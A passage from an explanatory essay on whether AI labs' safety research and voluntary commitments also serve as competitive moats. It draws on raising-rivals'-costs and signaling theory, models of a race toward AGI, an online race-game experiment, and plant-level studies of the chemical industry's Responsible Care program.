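# When AI labs' safety research also works as a competitive moat

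## How safety work can protect a firm from competition

AI safety research is technical work meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies also compete for customers, staff and investment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe both its safety work and its commercial business. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

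A lab's safety work can reduce risk, help build a moat, or do both. It reduces risk if expected harm is lower than it would have been without the work. A moat is a lasting advantage that competitors cannot cheaply copy or get around.

### Safety research and safety commitments

Safety research at the labs covers roughly five kinds of work. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon. In alignment training, they adjust a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model, which is hard because nobody writes its behavior line by line. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team trying to do this for its own AI. Security staff try to stop outsiders from stealing a model. Safeguards are barriers around a finished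 model, such as the separate AI models that screen users' requests to Claude and monitor its answers (Kahn, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, 2025).

AI labs publish far more on some safety problems than on others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one built simple examples of misaligned models to study, and none dealt with the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The count is now old and leaves out unpublished work, but the explanation for the gaps is more durable. Delaney and colleagues considered what a company gains from each kind of research in reputation, readiness for regulation and more useful products.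 They expected some neglected areas to stay neglected because companies gain so little from them.

A safety commitment is a promise that is supposed to limit what a company does later, whereas research produces a test, a tool or some knowledge. The most detailed commitments are safety frameworks, published policies that specify which safeguards apply when a model has certain capabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

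A company can easily do safety research without making or keeping safety promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on pledges that the US government collected from 2023 onward. Twelve got credit for advancing safety research, but only five for reporting safety evaluations. The promises also bind the labs only weakly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the labs write the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the text on their own.

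Other industries have a longer record with voluntary programs, in which firms follow safety or environmental rules beyond what the law requires. US trade associations in chemicals, oil, forestry and textiles set up several from the late 1980s onward. Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the codes mostly required certain procedures (a process standard) and seldom a certain result (an outcome standard). The chemical code, for example, required measures "appropriate to the risk level" in distribution, and each company judged what was appropriate. Some programs add third-party certification, a check by an outside auditor.

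Firms join such programs for several reasons besides wanting fewer accidents. One is pre-emption, which means acting voluntarily so that lawmakers see less need for a stricter rule. Nash thinks this was the main function of the chemical, oil and forestry codes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar bargain in AI, in which OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government while arguing against state-level rules. (In the same debate, Google asked for "federal pre-emption" in the legal sense of national law overriding state law.) Another reason is strategic signaling, or making a commitment for the impression it gives customers, regulators or the public, whether or not it reduces harm.

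### Five routes to private advantage

Safety work costs money, and a competitor that skips it can charge less or ship sooner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says there may be some profit in safe AI if the market demands it or labs fear costly regulation, but warns that racing can distort the calculation. It therefore matters whether safety work brings a firm any return. It could do so in five main ways, which affect rivals very differently.

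The most direct protection is a more reliable product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more helpful, which Delaney and colleagues count as its largest benefit to companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability." A more reliable product takes sales from rivals without raising their costs. Rivals can recover by copying the technique, so a lab that publishes its safety research gives away part of its advantage. Delaney and colleagues list this among the reasons a lab might not publish.

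A reputation for safety is harder to copy. Most buyers can't inspect a model's safety themselves, so they rely on the company's reputation. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Rivals again lose customers without facing higher costs. American textile makers tried the same approach in 1992 with an environmental program meant to set their cloth apart from cheap imports. About a third of the trade association's members took part, and Nash found that those members tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes. It is hard to tell from cases like Salesforce's how much a reputation for safety earns an AI company, because Kahn also reports that Claude won business largely by being better at tasks such as coding.

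Safety work may also reduce a firm's liability or bring lighter inspection. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, observes that a firm that follows its industry's standard practices can cite them in court as evidence of care, even if it pollutes more than its peers. Membership in a self-regulation program then works like insurance against liability, and it mostly doesn't affect rivals unless inspectors with limited time inspect them instead.

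This protection has limits for AI companies. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A partial shield from liability helps little if the damage exceeds anything a company could pay. Government attention can also increase. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This could include enforcement that similar rivals might escape, which would give them an advantage. But Anthropic is describing a response to its advocacy, and a lab that did the same research quietly might not provoke it.

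Rivals benefit more reliably when safety work improves the whole industry's reputation. After a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies too. The public could not tell careful firms from careless ones and blamed them all. Preventing another such disaster therefore protects every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing, and so does successful pre-emption. This invites free riding, in which firms enjoy a program's shared benefits without doing the costly work. Lenox suggests that large firms keep investing anyway because they have such a large stake in the industry's reputation. Protecting that reputation may be a good reason to invest in safety, but it doesn't give a firm a moat against its rivals.

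Finally, a lab's practice can become a rule that others must meet. Lenox describes leading firms lobbying the government to impose their own standard on everyone, which ends free riding and makes it harder for new firms to enter. The rule hardly affects rivals that already comply, but the others must pay to meet it. Small ones may suffer most, because a fixed cost such as a compliance team weighs more on a small company. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant playing up threats to win support for rules that Anthropic was best placed to follow. Anthropic had endorsed a California law requiring developers of powerful AI to disclose what they do to prevent catastrophes. A lab that asks for a binding rule may have other aims, but it is not trying to pre-empt that rule.

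### Harm and rivals' costs

It is better to sort these cases by whether the safety work reduces expected harm and whether it raises rivals' costs than by labels such as "genuine" or "self-serving". The examples below are invented.

| | Rivals' costs rise | Rivals' costs do not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls** | A lab develops a test that reliably catches models able to help make a deadly virus. A new law requires every developer to run it, and small developers must hire specialists. | A lab gives away a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Competitors install it in an afternoon. |
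| **Harm does not fall** | A lab persuades a regulator to require a 400-page safety report in a format the lab already uses. Nobody acts on the reports, and smaller firms pay consultants to write them. | A lab publishes a list of principles that describes what it was already doing. |

The table's columns show only whether something raises rivals' costs. A trusted name belongs on the right because it takes customers from rivals without making their products more expensive to build, though it may be the stronger moat. A lab doesn't automatically profit from a rule in the left column, because it usually has to obey the rule too. Roughly, it gains only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the lab's own cost per sale. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains by making its competitors' costs rise by more than its own.

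A measure's position can also change. If a legislature made the free filter compulsory and required an annual audit, the filter would shift to the left, even though it wouldn't stop any more attacks than before.

### Why motive and effect need separate evidence

The table deliberately omits why the lab acted. A safety measure can make money and still be real, though people who discover the profit often conclude that the measure must be fake. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots both less offensive and easier to sell.

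Delaney and colleagues think that AI companies may prefer to develop their own safety tests so that they can shape them to their own benefit. This could be harmless or even helpful, since a company's engineers know technical details that outsiders can't see. But a company could also write a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. The commercial motive is the same in both cases, so an investigator who has established the motive still has to examine the test.

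Sincerity is no better as evidence that a safeguard works, because a team may believe wholeheartedly in one that users learn to evade within a week. Investors can infer something about what Anthropic's founders wanted from its legal purpose, but not how often its safeguards fail. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, made a similar complaint about interpretability: "detection is not prevention". Researchers can honestly and skilfully discover that a model is dangerous and still have no way to make it safe. The reviewers also judged companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to their practice, and for risk assessment the index counts only what companies have carried out.

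A firm's motive for adopting a safeguard is useful for guessing how long the safeguard will last. One that customers pay for will probably survive as long as they keep paying. One that exists because a few executives believe in it depends on those executives staying and on investors tolerating the expense.

### Selection, and how researchers deal with it

Comparing the firms that joined a program with those that didn't is a misleading way to judge whether the program lowered harm, because of selection bias. Firms that join already differ from those that stay out.

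In a hypothetical industry of twenty companies, ten are careful and have 2 accidents a year each, and ten are careless and have 6. A voluntary safety program opens that has no effect on accidents. If eight careful companies and two careless ones join, members average 2.8 accidents and non-members 5.2, so the program appears to have cut accidents by nearly half. If eight careless companies and two careful ones join instead, the averages are swapped and the program appears harmful. If this second group joined a program that did halve its members' accidents, their average would fall from 5.2 to 2.6, but the program would appear to have almost no effect because non-members average 2.8.

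Both patterns occur in real industries. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's program, perhaps for the legal cover. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs and found that cleaner firms were more likely to join at least one of them. The programs that didn't disproportionately attract dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Selection could therefore bias the numbers in either direction.

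Researchers have three common ways of correcting for it.

Matching pairs each member with a non-member that looked similar before the program began, so a careless company that joined is compared with a careless one that didn't. The method fails when the two differ in something the researcher can't observe, such as how seriously their managers take safety.

Instrumental variables rely on an outside factor that makes firms more likely to join but has no other connection with harm, such as a trade association that happened to recruit in some regions but not others. The researcher compares firms exposed to that factor with firms that weren't, and the result is only as credible as the claim that no other connection exists.

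Difference-in-differences compares how much members' harm changed after they joined with how much non-members' harm changed over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed gap between the two groups. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the program, so its estimate is wrong if firms joined because they were already improving.

All three methods work best with many firms. Lenox and Nash studied more than 4,000 across chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Only 12 AI companies had new or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That is a very small sample for a matching study, and one unusual company could change the result substantially.

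## What economic models and laboratory games predict

There are too few AI companies for a good statistical comparison, so arguments about whether their safety work is a moat rely heavily on economic theory. An economic model can show which conditions an account of a lab's behavior depends on, and some popular accounts depend on quite specific ones. It can't establish what any particular lab has done.

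### Raising rivals' costs

Antitrust law has long dealt with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller competitors leave the market, then raises its prices again. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that raising competitors' costs is often a better plan. A competitor with higher costs quickly cuts its output, which raises the market price, so the large firm doesn't have to lose money first or drive the competitor out. The threat is also more believable than a threat to cut prices, since a firm can often make the change hard to undo. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out competitors while costing the large firm almost nothing.

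In one economic model, a dominant firm serves whatever demand many small firms leave over. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It profits if the price it can charge at its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. The effect is largest when buyers can't easily do without the product, because then a small drop in supply causes a large rise in price.

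### A worked example

Suppose two firms, a leader and a rival, sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 40 to make. When each firm sells 20 units, neither can raise its profit by changing only its own output, so the price settles at 60 and each firm earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

Now a safety rule adds 3 to the leader's cost per unit and 12 to the rival's, perhaps because the leader already does most of what the rule requires. The rival cuts its output from 20 to 13, the leader expands from 20 to 22, and the price rises to 65. The rival earns 13 on each of its 13 units, for a profit of 169. The leader earns 22 on each of its 22 units, for a profit of 484, which is 21% more than before the rule even though its costs rose.

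To see when this happens, start with the leader's best output for any given output of the rival, which is half of (100 − the rival's output − the leader's unit cost). The rival's best output has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives:

leader's output = (100 − 2 × leader's unit cost + rival's unit cost) ÷ 3

In this market a firm's margin per unit equals its output, so its profit is its output squared, and the two rise and fall together. If the rule adds *a* to the leader's unit cost and *b* to the rival's, the leader's output changes by (*b* − 2*a*) ÷ 3. The leader therefore gains only if the rival's increase is more than twice its own. An equal increase leaves the leader worse off. For example, if the rule adds 6 to both firms' unit costs, each sells 18 and earns 324, less than either earned before.

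The factor of two applies to a market with two firms. It drops to 1.25 when the leading firm has four rivals that all face the same cost increase, because the rule then raises costs for more of the industry and the price rises further. A leading firm with many competitors can therefore profit from a fairly small cost advantage.

| | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
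|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Unit costs rise by 3 (leader) and 12 (rival) | 65 | 484 | 169 | 612.5 | 1,265.5 |
| Both unit costs rise by 6 | 64 | 324 | 324 | 648 | 1,296 |

Consumer surplus is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than the price, and total surplus adds the two firms' profits. Under the unequal rule, buyers lose 187.5, the rival loses 231 and the leader gains 84, so total surplus falls by 334.5. Compliance spending accounts for 222 of that, and the other 112.5 is the lost value of the five units the firms no longer make.

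The rule is still worth having if it reduces expected harm, measured in the same units, by more than 334.5. If an accident would do 50,000 units of damage and has a 1% chance of happening without the rule, the rule has to bring that chance below about 0.33%. The economic model can't be used to estimate how far the rule would lower the chance, so that estimate has to come from people who understand the product and how it fails.

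The equal rule costs society only 304. If both rules prevented the same harm, the equal one would be better for society, but the leader would still lobby for the unequal one. A firm's strong support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that no cheaper rule would work as well.

The example also assumes that buyers don't care about safety. Salop and Scheffman allow for a strategy that raises demand as well as costs, which can leave consumers better off even at a higher price. If buyers would pay 6 more for each unit made under the equal rule, the extra revenue equals the extra cost and neither firm loses.

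### Fixed costs that drive a rival out

A rule can impose fixed costs as well. Suppose the unequal rule also requires a testing facility that costs 180 however much a firm sells, and the leader built one years ago. The leader has already spent the money, so the requirement doesn't affect its decisions. The rival would earn 169 and pay 180, so it leaves the market rather than lose 11.

With the rival gone, the leader expands its output from 22 to 28.5 units. The two firms together sold 35, so the price rises from 65 to 71.5. The leader's profit rises to about 812, and total surplus falls to about 1,218. Either half of the rule alone would have left the rival in the market, with a profit of 220 if it only had to pay for the facility, or 169 if it only faced the higher unit cost. The combination is a moat in the full sense because it also keeps out newcomers with the rival's costs.

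A leader can gain even if it has to pay the same fixed cost as everyone else. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that this holds in a wide range of market models, and that the firm behind the increase may even be less efficient than the one it excludes. Suppose a compulsory audit costs each firm 410 in the original market, with no other rule. The two firms each earned 400 before the audit, so each would lose 10 if both stayed. If one left, the other would earn 900 before paying for the audit and 490 after, which is more than the 400 it earned at the start.

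However, the leader might be the one to leave the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm would be foolish to push for such a cost and then quit, so its rivals should infer that it plans to stay. That seems right for a well-funded firm, but less certain for two evenly matched labs that can both borrow for years while losing money.

### Signals that separate firms and signals that don't

Economists' theory of signaling explains when customers are right to trust a firm's reputation for safety.

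Suppose half of all labs are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell which is which. Customers would pay a lab $10 million a year more if they knew it was careful. A demanding outside audit costs a careful lab $4 million and a careless one $12 million, because the careless lab has more to fix. Careful labs buy the audit and gain $6 million. Careless labs don't, since they would spend $12 million to gain $10 million. Customers can then tell the labs apart by whether they have the audit, which economists call a separating equilibrium.

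Suppose that instead of the audit, labs can publish a pledge that costs a careful lab $2 million and a careless one $3 million. If every lab publishes it, customers can't use it to tell which labs are careful, so they pay each lab about $5 million extra, reflecting the even odds that it is careful. A lab without the pledge would look careless and get no extra payment, so even the careless labs keep pledging. Economists call this outcome, in which both types of lab send the same signal, a pooling equilibrium.

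A signal is informative only if a careful lab can afford it and a careless lab would lose by sending it. Expense alone isn't enough, because if a pledge cost every lab $11 million, no lab would make it. Outsiders judging a commitment should therefore ask what it would cost a lab that didn't intend to be careful.

How much customers learn from a safety measure also doesn't determine how much it reduces harm. An audit that only sorts labs into more and less careful groups doesn't change how they operate, although harm may fall if customers move to the more careful group. If every lab installs the same effective filter, customers can't use it to choose between labs, but it still blocks dangerous requests at all of them.

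### Pre-empting a stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can pre-empt stricter laws. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens who want a stricter law then decide whether a campaign is still worth the cost of organizing and lobbying.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If firms voluntarily take steps worth 71, the public has no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid the strict law. If a campaign would cost 90, steps worth 11 are enough to stop it. Firms therefore do more when the threat of regulation is stronger. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where releases fell more in places with more members of conservation groups.

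So pre-emption can leave both sides better off and still prevent less harm than the law would have. Someone who assumes the law was never going to pass will compare 71 with zero and count the program as a success, while someone who thinks the law was close will compare it with 100. The argument also holds only if firms keep their promises after the campaign has broken up. If a company can quietly drop a voluntary measure a year later, the public has given up its chance at a law in exchange for one year of safety.

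### Rules and safety investment along the supply chain

Businesses often put their own names on products that use an AI model trained by another company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

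Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would be best for their industry's combined profit. Fewer accidents lower a business's costs, which helps it take sales from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Competition here raises safety, the reverse of the usual worry. The provider, however, may spend too little, because it can't charge customers for all the benefit they get from its safety work. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice but not catastrophes, so it isn't evidence that the market will guard against those.

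In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety rule raises investment, although a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak rule can backfire. In their model, a general-purpose developer makes a system somewhat safe, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and makes it safer. The two share the revenue.

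A small example shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose a developer and a specialist each receive 2 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the units it adds. In the full model the two bargain over how to share the revenue, but here the split stays equal. With no rule, each adds one unit, so final safety is 2 and each earns 4 − 1 = 3. Then a regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 1.6. The specialist must now reach 1.6 whatever the developer does, so the developer adds nothing. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6, the developer's profit rises to 3.2, and the specialist's falls to 0.64.

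Regulating both companies can fix this. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 1.1 and the final product 2.2, safety rises above its original level and each company earns 3.19. Each company would have liked to invest more if it could count on the other doing the same, and the rule provides that assurance.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the simplified cost function in Laufer and colleagues' model and its lack of direct competition between specialists. It is hard to say which set-up is closer to real AI markets. The backfiring example is still a reason to check where in the chain a rule applies before assuming it reduces harm. A lab could sincerely support a weak rule on its business customers and profit from it, even if the rule made the final products less safe.

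### Can one cautious lab slow the others?

In the two-firm example, a cost that falls equally on both firms hurts both, but that can change when they share the risk of a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

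As more firms join the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose. It also argues that well-designed liability would deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. The same underlying failures cause both smaller accidents and the catastrophe, so a firm that fears paying for the smaller accidents will hold back. That partly answers the worry that no company could pay for a catastrophe.

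A firm in this position might be able to slow the whole race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all can end up better off. Roughly, a firm whose competitor moves slowly has less need for speed and can put more into safety.

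Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the model also explains why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A common rule would relieve them of the pressure to keep up. This motive differs from the one in Salop and Scheffman's model, where the leading firm wants its rivals' costs to rise by more than its own. A company with either motive would ask for regulation, so observers can't tell from the request alone which one it has.

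In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is much less hopeful about a single lab's restraint. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

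Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. A body that set one pace for all three labs would accept the month if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25%, which is just the monthly cost of waiting for the profits. A racing lab needs a cut of about 8.3%. The formula is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs (3), *r* is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), *κ* measures how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half). The first term comes to 0.75%. It is three times the cost of waiting because each lab counts only a third of the danger that it creates. The second term, 7.5%, is the lure of taking the prize from the other two.

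In Gan's calibration, the racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that doesn't limit speed, and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race.

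The 18 months and the 75% are inputs borrowed from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at exactly that speed. Only the comparison with the common rule is a result of the model. The rule is also extreme, because leaving 0.06% of computing power for capability research is close to a halt. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. If the starting chance is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, which is a much smaller gain.

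### Which assumptions divide the race models

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that rivals slow down when one firm credibly does. Gan quantifies this response and finds it modest. These findings conflict less than they first appear to, and the remaining disagreement comes from three assumptions.

One difference between the models is what a cautious lab does with the resources it frees. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms trade speed directly against safety, so a slower firm is safer, and its rivals can make the same trade. Gan fixes every lab's safety spending at 5% of its computing power and assumes that whatever a lab takes away from capability research goes to serving customers, so a slower lab gains safety only from the extra time.

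Whether restraint spreads also depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. Gan shows that when one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the ratio of the prize to what each surviving lab gets anyway exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. This threshold is 0 for two labs, so the other lab always slows. It is 3 for three labs and 8 for four. Below the threshold, the rivals speed up. Gan's calibration has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't affect the others, but a drastic one does. Restraint should therefore spread more easily between two leading labs competing for a huge prize than among four competing for a moderate one.

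Finally, the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't adjust it in response to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately what the other is doing, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow, and the race ends at a definite point. Both may race until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each doubts that the other is rational. But better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

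Their later model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety knowledge advances in the background. Firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back, even without a government rule, when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Gan accepts that letting labs respond over time could change the results.

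The two approaches also predict opposite effects of safety research on a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, since firms that stay within the safe limit can still grow quickly. In Gan's model, labs race harder when safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if their speed didn't change, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. Safety research still reduces risk in this model, but the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

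In Gan's model, going from three labs to two also lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 53%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation can make the race safer. A rule that creates a moat might therefore reduce harm by driving out a competitor. This argument serves the interests of established labs. Unlike the two-firm example, Gan's model has no consumer demand or prices, so it doesn't count buyers' losses from a more concentrated industry.

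Gan describes a way to slow the race by removing the moat. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign competitors can read whatever is published.

All these models assume how much safer AI becomes with more time or more safety spending, which is the question that matters most for risk reduction. Gan fits that relationship to a judgment in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Fudenberg and Koh assume safety advances at a fixed speed. If researchers learned nothing useful from extra time, delay in Gan's model would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. The dispute about whether restraint spreads matters only if restraint makes AI at least somewhat safer.

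### People playing an AI race

Real people may not behave like the firms in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play technology companies racing in pairs. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

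The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

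The main analysis covered 338 players and 2,888 decisions. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction in advance that unsafe play would be less common at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe play was narrowly statistically significant. Players' willingness to gamble, tested separately, didn't predict unsafe play.

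Some unsafe play made good sense in this game, so the high rates don't show that people are reckless. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win and carries at most a 10% chance of a setback. A player who never takes that risk gets only half the prize.

The more interesting results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data. In one of them, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits the idea that unsafe behavior spreads between competitors. The analysis they had planned before seeing the data, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gives weaker evidence. Its estimate is less than half as large as in a comparable later analysis and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p*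 = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Players who have fallen behind may well take more risks, but a replication that registered this prediction in advance would be far more convincing.

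Every player in the experiment had a competitor, so without a comparison group playing alone, it can't show that competition itself causes unsafe choices. A player's setback also didn't harm the opponent, whereas the race models depend on a catastrophe that hits everyone. And players couldn't make binding promises, so the game didn't test whether a credible commitment to caution slows a rival, a question on which Gan differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A version with a shared disaster and a costly, visible pledge would come much closer to testing this, even with stakes of a few pounds.

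## Plant-level studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The American chemical industry has faced a situation similar to that game. One company's disaster hurt all the others, and they responded with a public pledge, Responsible Care. Federal rules required chemical plants to report their toxic releases and worst accidents, so economists could compare thousands of plants by whether their owners had made the pledge.

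### What members had to do

King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favorable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, partly because of the Bhopal disaster. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a company that cleaned up on its own would have received little credit for it.

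In 1988 the main US chemical trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care, which its Canadian counterpart had introduced two years earlier. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals. Members had to take part in the program or leave the association. *Voluntary Codes* (2004) points out that many other countries' associations don't require this, so the American results may not carry over to them.

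The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Three codes dealt with the plant: pollution prevention, process safety (avoiding fires, explosions and leaks) and employee health and safety. A fourth covered emergency planning and relations with neighbors. The last two, on distribution and product stewardship, asked companies to check how suppliers and customers handled chemicals and to train those who needed it.

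Responsible Care's codes were process standards. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and ranked creating less waste above recycling, and recycling above treatment. It didn't specify how large the reduction had to be. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it didn't expel anyone for this. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

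Antitrust law, which guards against competitive moats, was part of the reason Responsible Care was hard to enforce. It often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, because established companies could use the same power to hurt a rival. The association relied on embarrassment instead. At regional meetings, executives of leading companies pressed their counterparts at slower companies to catch up.

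Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe a test by the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), which campaigns on consumer and environmental issues. In 1992, PIRG called 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but when PIRG repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information. The peer reviewers checked that a company had suitable management systems, but didn't measure its emissions or check whether it had broken regulations.

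### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used it to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers federal emergency rules. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the amounts that trigger the rules.

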